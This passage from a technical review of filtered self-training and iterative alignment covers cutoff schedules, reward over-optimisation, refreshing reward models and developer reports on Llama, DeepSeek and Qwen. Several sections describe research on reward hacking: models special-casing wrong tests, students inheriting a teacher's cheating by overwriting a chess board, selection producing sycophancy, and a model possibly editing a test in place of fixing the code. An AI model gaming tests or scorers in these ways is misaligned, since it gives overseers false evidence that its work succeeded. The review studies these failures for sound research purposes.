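| Correct answers from 4 listed approaches | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| Wrong answers from 4 listed approaches | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| Correct answers from 4 branches of a tree | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |

Four deliberately different samples did far better than 64 ordinary ones. Even training only on wrong answers from listed approaches beat training on correct answers from ordinary sampling. The model probably learned to try different approaches, which helps with problems where its usual approach nearly always fails. It would be risky to extend this result to easier problems, where wrong answers are less useful, or to alignment, where varied harmful answers are still harmful. Gurung and colleagues averaged results over three seeds but ran only one round of training, so the experiment does not show whether the variety lasts.

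*Mixing in earlier or human data.* Retaining a fixed share of reference data limits drift, as the image experiments with repeated preference showed. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that even a shrinking share can remove the error when the model otherwise copies itself. If outside data make up a share αₜ of round t, that round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − αₜ. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the error is left after nine rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the share halves each round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, about 29% of the error remains permanently.

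This calculation leaves out selection. A filter that pushes the policy in the same direction every round has to be offset every round, so a share of human data that shrinks toward zero would probably not preserve variety in iterative alignment. The few human translations in ReST's training data, for instance, had little influence.

Restarting from the original model each round helped ReST-EM on an unfamiliar programming test, but it does not fix problems in the training data. I-SHEEP also restarted every round, and its models still declined, presumably because each round's examples came from the previous round's model. A developer can instead return to a good checkpoint. In Lin's experiment, training for 20 more steps from the checkpoint at step 50 ended at 81%, while 20 more from step 150 ended at zero. Each was run only once, so the result supports saving checkpoints often but not any particular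 rule for choosing between them.

### What a change of cutoff could affect

Changing the cutoff during training cannot fix some of these failures. Lin's grader returned only pass or fail, so no cutoff could have changed which programs counted. The early-stopping results and the difference between Reinforce and GRPO suggest that the optimiser and the length of training were responsible instead. Which skills a model loses depends mainly on which prompts the training includes, so a stricter filter on mathematics answers cannot preserve its ability to translate.

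Strict filters cause some of the loss of variety, because they keep fewer answers and so miss more of the rare approaches. Loosening the cutoff helps if the extra answers are correct. Drawing more samples at the same cutoff has the same benefit without admitting worse answers, but takes more computation.

The schedule matters most when the scorer gives its highest scores to wrong answers. This illustration uses the three answers from Lu and colleagues' example, with scores of 0 for the common wrong answer, 1 for the correct one and 2 for the rare wrong one. It assumes unlimited samples and a model that exactly copies whatever the filter keeps. The share of correct answers then changes as follows.

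| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff at 0.5 | 19% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Cutoff that rises from 0.5 to 1.5 in round 3 | 19% | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Top quarter | 19% | 76% | 84% | 36% | 0% |
| Best-of-4 | 19% | 55% | 82% | 53% | 8% |

The fixed cutoff stops selecting once the common mistake is gone, so the rare one stays at 5%. For the same reason, it leaves an improving policy little to learn from. The other rules keep selecting and eventually replace the correct answer with the one the scorer rates highest. Lowering the rising cutoff again in round 4 would not bring the correct answer back.

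The example does not show how often real scorers favour certain answers in this way, and with an accurate scorer the continued selection would help. None of the long runs here compared fixed, rising and falling cutoffs while also measuring variety. Kruszewski and colleagues propose, but did not run, a related experiment that starts with a low α to keep many kinds of solution, then raises it gradually to favour accuracy.

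## Tests of whether filtering rewards the wrong behaviour

A stricter filter selects for the scorer's errors as well as for quality. The damage depends mostly on how large the rarest errors are.

### Quality plus error

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected quality of an answer with a given score is

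average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of any gain in score is real. With both variances at 1, best-of-4 raises the average score by 1.5 and quality by 0.7, while best-of-64 raises them by 3.3 and 1.7. Half of the selection is wasted, but stricter selection always improves quality.

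Raising the cutoff can stop helping if very large scoring errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, raising an absolute cutoff eventually returns the average quality of accepted answers to that of unfiltered ones. This happens because an extreme score then nearly always comes from a huge error rather than an excellent answer.

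A simplified example shows the pattern over a limited range. Answer quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer measures it exactly, except that one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality, contains a trick that adds 10 to its score.

| Cutoff | Answers that pass | Share of passing answers that use the trick | Average quality of passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.52 |
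| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 |

The average score of the passing answers rises from 1.6 to 9.8 over the same range, so a developer who looked only at this score would choose the worst cutoff.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps rising with the cutoff as long as better answers exist. To find out which case is more realistic, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards, on text that the chat model would almost never write. These results are reassuring about the two reward models tested, but samples of this size reveal little about errors rarer than one in 10,000. Kwa and colleagues also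 note that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem if the reward distribution has a heavy tail. A policy can then provably reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying very close to the original policy, by rarely producing an answer with an extremely high score.

### Where real quality peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimised before its real quality falls, which they call *over-optimisation*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to compare pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then selected answers with a small model and graded them with the gold model.

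For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), with d = √KL.

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward model's flaws cancel it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000.

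If the peak were at n = 64, the gain would not return to zero until n was almost 900,000. No developer would sample that many answers to a prompt, but repeated training could have a similar effect. If each round copied the selected answers perfectly, three rounds of best-of-4 would equal best-of-64, and ten would equal best-of-1,048,576. This is only an illustration, because real training copies the answers imperfectly and Gao and colleagues did not test repeated rounds. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the decline after the peak.

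Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original policy.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how the peak gain depends on the amount of preference data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact law is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both.

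Gao and colleagues used clean labels, whereas people often disagree about which answer is better. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work by Dubois and colleagues in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. That work added 25% label noise, about the rate at which real annotators disagree, and best-of-n then got worse beyond n = 16. In the ideal case, only two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-16. However, RAFT's human raters preferred the model trained with best-of-32 to the one trained with best-of-8, so 16 is not a general limit.

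*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

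### Choosing how strictly to select

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n as a way of answering users. A round of best-of-n training is meant to make the model copy the same distribution of answers. They prove that, as n grows, true quality changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

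They also derive a condition for the turning point. Let u be an answer's percentile by reward-model score, from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be the true quality of answers at that percentile. At the best n,

∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. A small increase in n therefore lowers the probability of answers below that percentile and raises the probability of those above it. At the best n, these two changes have equal and opposite effects on quality. The percentile is the 78th for n = 4 and the 98th for n = 64, so a strict filter depends on the reward model's highest scores being accurate.

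Suppose an answer's true quality equals its score percentile up to the 95th, and is zero above that because the top 5% of answers exploit the scorer. Average quality is then 0.45 without selection, 0.62 with best-of-4, 0.39 with best-of-16 and 0.04 with best-of-64. In the ideal case, zero, one, two and three rounds of best-of-4 give the same results. One round is best, and a second leaves the policy worse than at the start.

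Khalaf and colleagues find the turning point with an algorithm, HedgeTune, which needs a sample of answers scored by both the reward model and a more trustworthy judge. They tested it on instruction-following data with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs with 25% label noise, true reward rose and then fell as n increased, and they could find a value of n near the peak. When a reward model's scores always disagreed with the true reward, it was best not to select at all. They describe HedgeTune's calibration as a one-time step, but a developer who trains in rounds would have to repeat it, because the percentiles change whenever the policy does.

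Another option is the softer selection that Ferbach and colleagues studied, in which the highest-scoring answer is the most likely to be chosen but isn't always chosen. In a test where the reward model was misleading only about its top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft selection reached about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n once n was around 50. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also found that softer selection helps most when the reward model is poor.

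### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

After ReST's human ratings fell in the second Grow step, Gulcehre and colleagues suggested retraining the reward model on new judgements of the latest policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the large model compared pairs of answers that the latest policy had given to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons, and PPO then trained a 410-million-parameter policy to raise the small model's score. The experiment used reinforcement learning instead of a filter, but the policy could exploit the small reward model in the same way.

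The first round's policy scored below zero on the true measure after its KL divergence passed about 200 nats. Policies that restarted from the original model with refreshed reward models stayed above zero even at high divergence. Improvements became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In the ideal case, best-of-4 would need about 145 rounds to move a policy 200 nats. Divergences under different training methods are not directly comparable, but a few rounds of filtering are unlikely to cause damage as severe as in the first round.

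Wolf and colleagues tested several ways of using the accumulated comparisons. Pooling all of them worked best, but by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as the latest batch. Sampling from every round while keeping the total constant was only slightly better than using the latest batch alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data. Using only the latest batch still clearly beat the first round, which suggests that fresh comparisons help even when their number stays the same.

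The results also depended on which weights each round started from. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, damage from early rounds persisted, and the average true score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights improved the average steadily but did not repair the worst runs. A better reward model can therefore fail to repair a policy that earlier rounds have damaged. Most settings were run with eight random seeds, but the models were small and the judge was simulated.

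Refreshing the reward model can also change how strict an absolute cutoff is. Training on comparisons doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so a cutoff of 0.8 may be strict under one reward model and loose under the next. In their measurements, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the original policy averaged zero. A developer could do the same before applying a fixed or rising cutoff.

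### When the model judges its own answers

In a self-rewarding loop, the model grades its own answers, so the scorer changes every round without any new outside judgements. The filter improves if training makes the model better at recognising good answers, as may have happened in I-SHEEP, and gets worse if training strengthens a bias.

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers flatter the user, and the judge passes flattering answers at twice the rate of equally good plain ones. If the judge stays the same, exact filtering doubles the odds of flattery each round, and the share of flattering answers rises to 33%, 50% and then 67%. If the judge's bias also doubles each round, the share rises to 33%, 67% and then 94%. The average self-rating would go up in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the judge is drifting.

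A better test is to have each round's judge grade a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Huang, Fan and colleagues ran this kind of test on reward models trained on their own judgements, but the training loop did not include the policy, so the experiment could not show a policy learning to exploit its own judgements.

In other experiments, I-SHEEP's second-turn conversation scores dropped and Intuitor's accuracy in mathematics collapsed, and only outside tests revealed these declines. Developers of a self-judging loop therefore need an outside measure, even if they don't use it for training.

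### Training on answers screened for cheating

Better scorers reduce the number of bad answers in the training set, but even a filter that makes no mistakes is not always safe. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and showed it the tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, and a program could pass it only by treating the test's input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

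The researchers first used a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem and used a language model to select honest ones. They checked many of the results by hand and found two or three hacks that the language model had missed. The final training set had 146 answers, all of them honest programs as far as the researchers could tell.

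After training on these answers without the system prompt, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before. After training with the prompt, it hacked less often. A stricter cutoff would not have helped, because every answer in the set already met the filter's standard.

The filter checked only the final programs, but the model was also trained on the reasoning before them. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Training the model to produce such reasoning without being prompted probably made it think more often about passing the tests, and this sometimes led to a hack.

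To test whether the visible reasoning mattered, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. Every model hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it. The effect therefore extends beyond the model that wrote the data, whereas the effect of a purely hidden signal might not.

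One reader suggested that the judge might have missed some hacks. The researchers replied that an earlier multiple-choice version, which needed no judge, had shown the same effect. Another reader criticised their claim that the honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as normal training on hacks. The normal training had kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the two runs differed in more than their answers. Several readers asked for a run on the programs without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable. The researchers tested only this one type of task, and they don't believe the mechanism explains reward hacking in current frontier models.

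PLE changes the prompt in the same way for a good purpose. It generates answers with ethical principles in the prompt, then removes the principles for training. A developer who generates answers under a special prompt therefore needs to check what else the prompt changed in those answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Anyone who read the data in that experiment could see the talk of tests, but a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything but numbers and separators, then trained a "student" copy of the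 original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. With Qwen2.5-7B and its default system prompt, the share of responses naming wolves as the favourite animal rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. The students reached these figures only when tested with the same system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the share was at most about 13% for both. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can train instead of the whole model. It disappeared when all the weights were trained.

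*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It tuned the learning rate for each adapter size and used up to a million examples, and the trait transferred at every size, as well as when all the weights were trained. Training for 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes over 25,800 different ones. Adding more varied data, which usually makes filtered training more reliable, can therefore strengthen a hidden trait.

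More consequential behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) adjusted a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat in a computer chess task, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of other teachers. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone, and rejection sampling fine-tuning uses only the text.

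In another of their experiments, students did learn from text alone. The teacher was good at counting letters, and the student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. Students did not learn a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, from text alone.

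Checking each text's meaning more carefully does not solve the problem either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models paraphrased texts, and strict checks confirmed that the meaning had not changed. The student models' preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference and by 18 when they contradicted it.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in this way between the OLMo and Qwen models. But in iterative alignment, the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them are usually versions of the same model, which is the most favourable case for transfer. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model every round, so the latest policy acts as the teacher and the original model as the student. A trait that appeared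 in one round might survive the restart even if the filter removed every answer that showed it, but none of these experiments tested such a loop.

The paraphrase study suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that eight new kinds of training task transmitted animal preferences, and that its method could identify and block these preferences without harming performance on the task itself.

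### When selection creates the trait

In subliminal learning, the teacher already has the trait when it writes the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that a filter can create one from ordinary data. They start with a dataset of preference pairs and a system prompt s that describes a behaviour, such as answering in Spanish. For each pair of a better answer a and a worse answer b, they compute

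log [P(a | prompt, s) / P(a | prompt)] − log [P(b | prompt, s) / P(b | prompt)],

where P is a teacher model's probability of writing the answer. The score is high if the system prompt makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. They keep the top-scoring share of pairs, which is a relative cutoff, and train a student on them without the system prompt. The student then answers in Spanish, although the dataset contains none. The effect also works across model families.

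*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same method to choose 25,000 pairs from a public collection of 740,000. Depending on the system prompt, training on the selected pairs made several student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than both the untrained models and models trained on randomly selected pairs.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that most pairs have a tiny positive or negative connection with any given behaviour, and that selecting many pairs with a positive connection adds these up. Small effects add up in the same way when a reward model's scores are slightly correlated with an unwanted trait. If the correlation is 0.1 and both the scores and the trait are normally distributed, keeping the top-scoring 25,000 of 740,000 pairs shifts the average pair by 0.22 standard deviations towards the trait. That shift is too small to notice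 in any single pair, but it is 35 times the random error in an average of 25,000 pairs.

This calculation shows why reading a sample of the accepted answers may not reveal the problem. A more sensitive check is to train a second model on the same number of randomly chosen examples and compare how the two models behave. Both experiments selected for the trait on purpose, so the calculation does not show that ordinary reward models cause such effects.

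## What developers report about filtering in their own models

Companies that release language models sometimes publish technical reports on their training. These models are far larger than those in most experiments, and their developers trained them for real users, usually for alignment and problem solving together. The reports describe which selection rules developers chose and some of the problems they had, but rarely include tests of one rule against another.

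### Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early account in *Llama 2*. They trained five successive versions (V1 to V5) of Meta's chat models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, to be helpful and safe. For each version, they sampled K answers per prompt from the most recent model, kept the answer that their best current reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it. They do not report the value of K. This is best-of-n, as in RAFT, except that they also retrained the reward models as new human comparisons arrived. After V4, they followed this fine-tuning with PPO.

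Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for selection. The smaller models trained on its selected answers instead of their own, and the researchers left studying the effect of this for future work.

The best-known finding is that V3 was better overall than earlier versions but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Up to V3, each version trained only on samples from the version before it. The researchers then added the best samples from all earlier versions, and they say this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably. Every version started again from the base model, so V3 cannot have lost the skill through accumulated changes to its weights. More likely, V2's selected answers contained too few good rhymes.

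This is weak evidence that mixing in earlier data restores lost skills. Touvron and colleagues noticed the loss by reading the model's output and give no figures for the loss or the repair. The next version also had newer human comparisons and a new technique for making the model follow an instruction throughout a conversation. Adding old samples may also have given the filter more answers to choose from, which could help even if their age made no difference.

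The Llama 2 researchers also re-tuned the sampling temperature as training went on. For a model that had already been through this training, the temperature that produced the highest-scoring answer among 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. B-STaR's temperature also rose during training, but the Llama 2 researchers judged temperatures only by the reward model's scores.

On Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, that reward model agreed with people 80.7% of the time when they found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. As K grows, the top few answers are likely to be close in quality, so the final choice among them is often little better than chance. That does little harm if the answers are equally good, but it also means that a small, consistent bias in the reward model can determine the choice.

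To check for reward hacking, Touvron and colleagues also scored the models with a second reward model, trained on a range of public data. Its scores had not diverged from those of the main reward models, and the researchers suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. This is consistent with the later experiments on refreshing reward models, but the check was not fully independent because the main reward models were also trained partly on public data. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the final model beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, a lower win rate than Meta's own reward models had given it.

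Two other filters dealt with safety. The first, used during PPO, rewarded an answer for safety instead of helpfulness if it scored below a fixed cutoff of 0.15 on the safety reward model. On test data, 89% of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The second filter applied to answers that the model wrote with a safety instruction in its prompt. The researchers removed the instruction for training and kept an answer only if it scored higher than the original. Without this check, the instruction sometimes turned a good answer into a vague warning.

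The report also contains a rare measurement of variety in a released model. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts at a range of temperatures. Later versions still gave varied answers to creative prompts, such as requests for a poem, but their answers to factual questions became increasingly similar, even at high temperatures. Losing variety on factual questions is harmless if the answers are right. But the measure counts overlapping wording, so it could miss a loss of variety in the ideas behind the poems.

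### Llama 3

Meta described the next generation in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, in six rounds. In each round, the developers sampled answers from the latest policy, typically 10 to 30 per prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward for each prompt. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and other data, then ran DPO on pairs of answers that people had compared.

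A second filter, applied to all the training data, kept an example if its reward was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the highest possible rating. The two scores often disagreed, and keeping examples that did well on either one recovered the most good examples in Meta's internal tests. This combined filter can keep far more than a quarter of the data. If the Llama model gave its top rating to half the examples, and its ratings were unrelated to the rewards, 62.5% would pass.

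To keep the data varied and difficult, the developers also grouped similar conversations, ranked the conversations in each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and kept only those that were not too similar to the ones already kept. In early rounds, the data had too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so they wrote rules to remove such patterns or limit their share.

Meta's clearest evidence about strict filtering comes from programming. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each answer one point for correct code and one for good style, and the developers kept only answers with both points. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. Theory predicts this kind of loss when a strict cutoff applies to prompts of unequal difficulty. In ReST's translation experiments, by contrast, losing the hard sentences seemed to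 do little harm.

The developers revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until those answers passed, rather than lowering the cutoff, and they say this gave the best results. Repairing answers keeps hard prompts in the training set without admitting worse code, but it takes extra work and relies on the same judge. Meta gives no figures for the fall or the recovery and does not say how a looser cutoff would have performed.

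The models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly at programming when they trained on a larger model's answers. The 405-billion-parameter model did not improve when it trained on its own answers, and sometimes got worse. The developers therefore had the model write unit tests along with its solutions, and used software to check the code and run the tests. When a solution failed, the model revised it, and only dialogues that passed every check entered the training set of about one million. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

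When a program fails a test in this check, the model could change the test instead of the code. That is appropriate if the test is wrong, but it could also let a bad program pass. Meta acknowledges that the checks only approximate correctness.

For DPO, Meta set a minimum margin based on human ratings, using only pairs in which people had rated one answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other, the top two of four levels. Meta does not describe lowering this margin in later rounds, whereas PLE and UDASA lower their thresholds.

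### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek built *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mainly for mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. Its developers first fine-tuned a base model on thousands of examples selected for correct answers and readable reasoning. They then ran reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to generate a much larger dataset, fine-tuned the base model on that dataset, and ran reinforcement learning again.

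For the larger dataset, the developers sampled several answers per prompt, though they don't disclose how many, and kept only the correct ones. Some answers could be checked exactly, and for others the model DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a known solution. The developers also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples on subjects such as writing and translation, some of them from an older dataset. Mathematics made up 49% of the combined total.

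Most of the examples were single exchanges, and the developers warn that this may limit how well the model handles longer conversations. The warning is plausible, since I-SHEEP's second-turn scores fell sharply.

The report's most relevant evidence for alignment is about how long to rely on a flawed scorer. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used rewards for human preference only in the last 400. Longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one example, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The developers avoided trained reward models for reasoning problems because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. These findings come from reinforcement learning, but filtering with the same reward model for many rounds could cause similar problems.

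DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature, from 1.0 in the first stage of reinforcement learning to 0.7 in the second, because higher values produced incoherent text. For prompts in languages other than English, Llama 3's developers tried random temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds and settled on 0.6 in the last, partly because high temperatures made the model switch languages mid-answer. Raising the temperature is therefore not a general rule, although Llama 2's best temperature rose and a rising temperature helped in B-STaR.

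### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Newer reports describe more varied filters, often for a single stage of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists six reasons to discard an answer in the first stage of reasoning training: a wrong result, heavy repetition, guesswork, a mismatch between the reasoning and the summary, inappropriate changes of language or style, and suspected similarity to test questions. The developers also removed problems that an older model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a related model that handles images, describes filtering with reward models derived from the previous generation.

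*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical-world agents. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, the developers kept answers that scored at or above an absolute cutoff, set separately for each type of task, and favoured questions on which the accepted answers agreed. They collected about a million examples and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them.

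| Source | Answers kept | Where the filter applies | Changes or effects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues | Best-of-K, with K undisclosed | Successive versions of Llama 2 | Older samples added after V3 to repair lost skills, no figures |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Best of 10 to 30, then top quarter by reward or top judge rating | Six rounds | Strict code filter lowered performance, no figures; no schedule for the cutoff disclosed |
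| *DeepSeek-R1* | All correct, readable answers | Between two stages of reinforcement learning | No comparison of filters |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Correct answers that pass five other checks | First stage of reasoning training | Rule described for one stage |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | Answers approved by older reward models, among other checks | Before supervised fine-tuning | Rule described for one stage |
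| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | Answers that reach a cutoff for their task | Between two stages of reinforcement learning | Rule described for one stage |

None of these entries describes a cutoff that rises or falls on a schedule. The changes developers report are mostly to the prompts, the temperature, the scorer or the pool of samples.

Restarting from the pretrained model is more common. Developers did this for Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 after generating new data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach, with a preliminary model used only to build training data. The developers used it to find error-prone decisions in failed attempts at multi-step tasks, then generated similar cases with corrected actions. Like Llama 3's developers, they repaired failures instead of only discarding them. Most of their fine-tuning data came from the public Nemotron datasets, so the model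 also depends on other developers' selection decisions.

Some developers now merge several specialist models with a method that has no cutoff. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten specialists, each trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, act as teachers for one student model. The student writes its own answers, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to the teachers' by minimising

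Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i),

where wᵢ is the weight given to each teacher. This is *on-policy distillation*. Every answer contributes, so there is no acceptance rate to tune. But variety could still fall, because this form of KL divergence barely penalises the student for missing some of a teacher's good answers. Independent notes on *Kimi K3* describe a similar final step with nine specialists. Qwen3's smaller models also learned from its largest ones this way, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). Selection may still take place earlier, when developers fine-tune the specialists, but DeepSeek's account of this stage gives no filtering rule.

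DeepSeek-V4 also judges its own answers on tasks where they can't be checked exactly. Its developers use the policy itself instead of the usual reward models and train it to grade answers better against written criteria. They call the scoring highly robust and say it needs few human labels, but they don't report measurements of how the judge's errors changed during training.

The same report describes a filter that developers could introduce by accident. DeepSeek's computing cluster sometimes interrupts the model mid-answer. If the system restarted each interrupted answer from scratch, short answers would be more likely to be completed, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. Suppose every 1,000 tokens carry a 5% chance of interruption. A 1,000-token answer would then finish 95% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 60% of the time, so an even mix of the two would become 61%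 short answers. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token and resuming where the model stopped.

### Why these reports are weak evidence about selection rules

A model's success shows that its selection rule is compatible with good results, but other parts of training may have caused them. In each round, Llama 3's developers collected new human comparisons, changed the mix of training data and used harder prompts as the model improved. They also averaged the weights of models from different experiments. Nobody trained a second 405-billion-parameter model that differed only in its cutoff, which would have been extremely expensive.

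*daVinci-Agency* (2026), a study of long multi-step tasks, fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own attempts that had passed a filter and, separately, on 1,181 unfiltered attempts. The filtered version averaged 0.421 across several benchmarks and the unfiltered version 0.205, which was worse than before training. In theory, training a model on its own unfiltered answers leaves it unchanged, so part of the drop probably has another cause, such as overfitting to a small dataset. The result favours filtering, but it doesn't show how strict the filter should be or whether it should change between rounds.

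Developers also choose what to publish. Reported failures, such as Llama 2 getting worse at rhyming and Llama 3's code filter being too strict, are more credible than general claims of success because a company has little reason to invent them. But these reports include only failures that someone noticed and was willing to describe. The training round that hurt Llama 2's rhyming could also have removed skills that nobody tested.

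Outsiders know least about the strongest closed models. Touvron and colleagues complained in 2023 that the fine-tuning behind such products was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce, and Lambert still describes much of the leading research as hidden within large technology companies. The developers of these models may use changing thresholds, or may have tried and abandoned them, without saying so publicly, so the absence of changing thresholds from open reports is poor evidence that they don't work.
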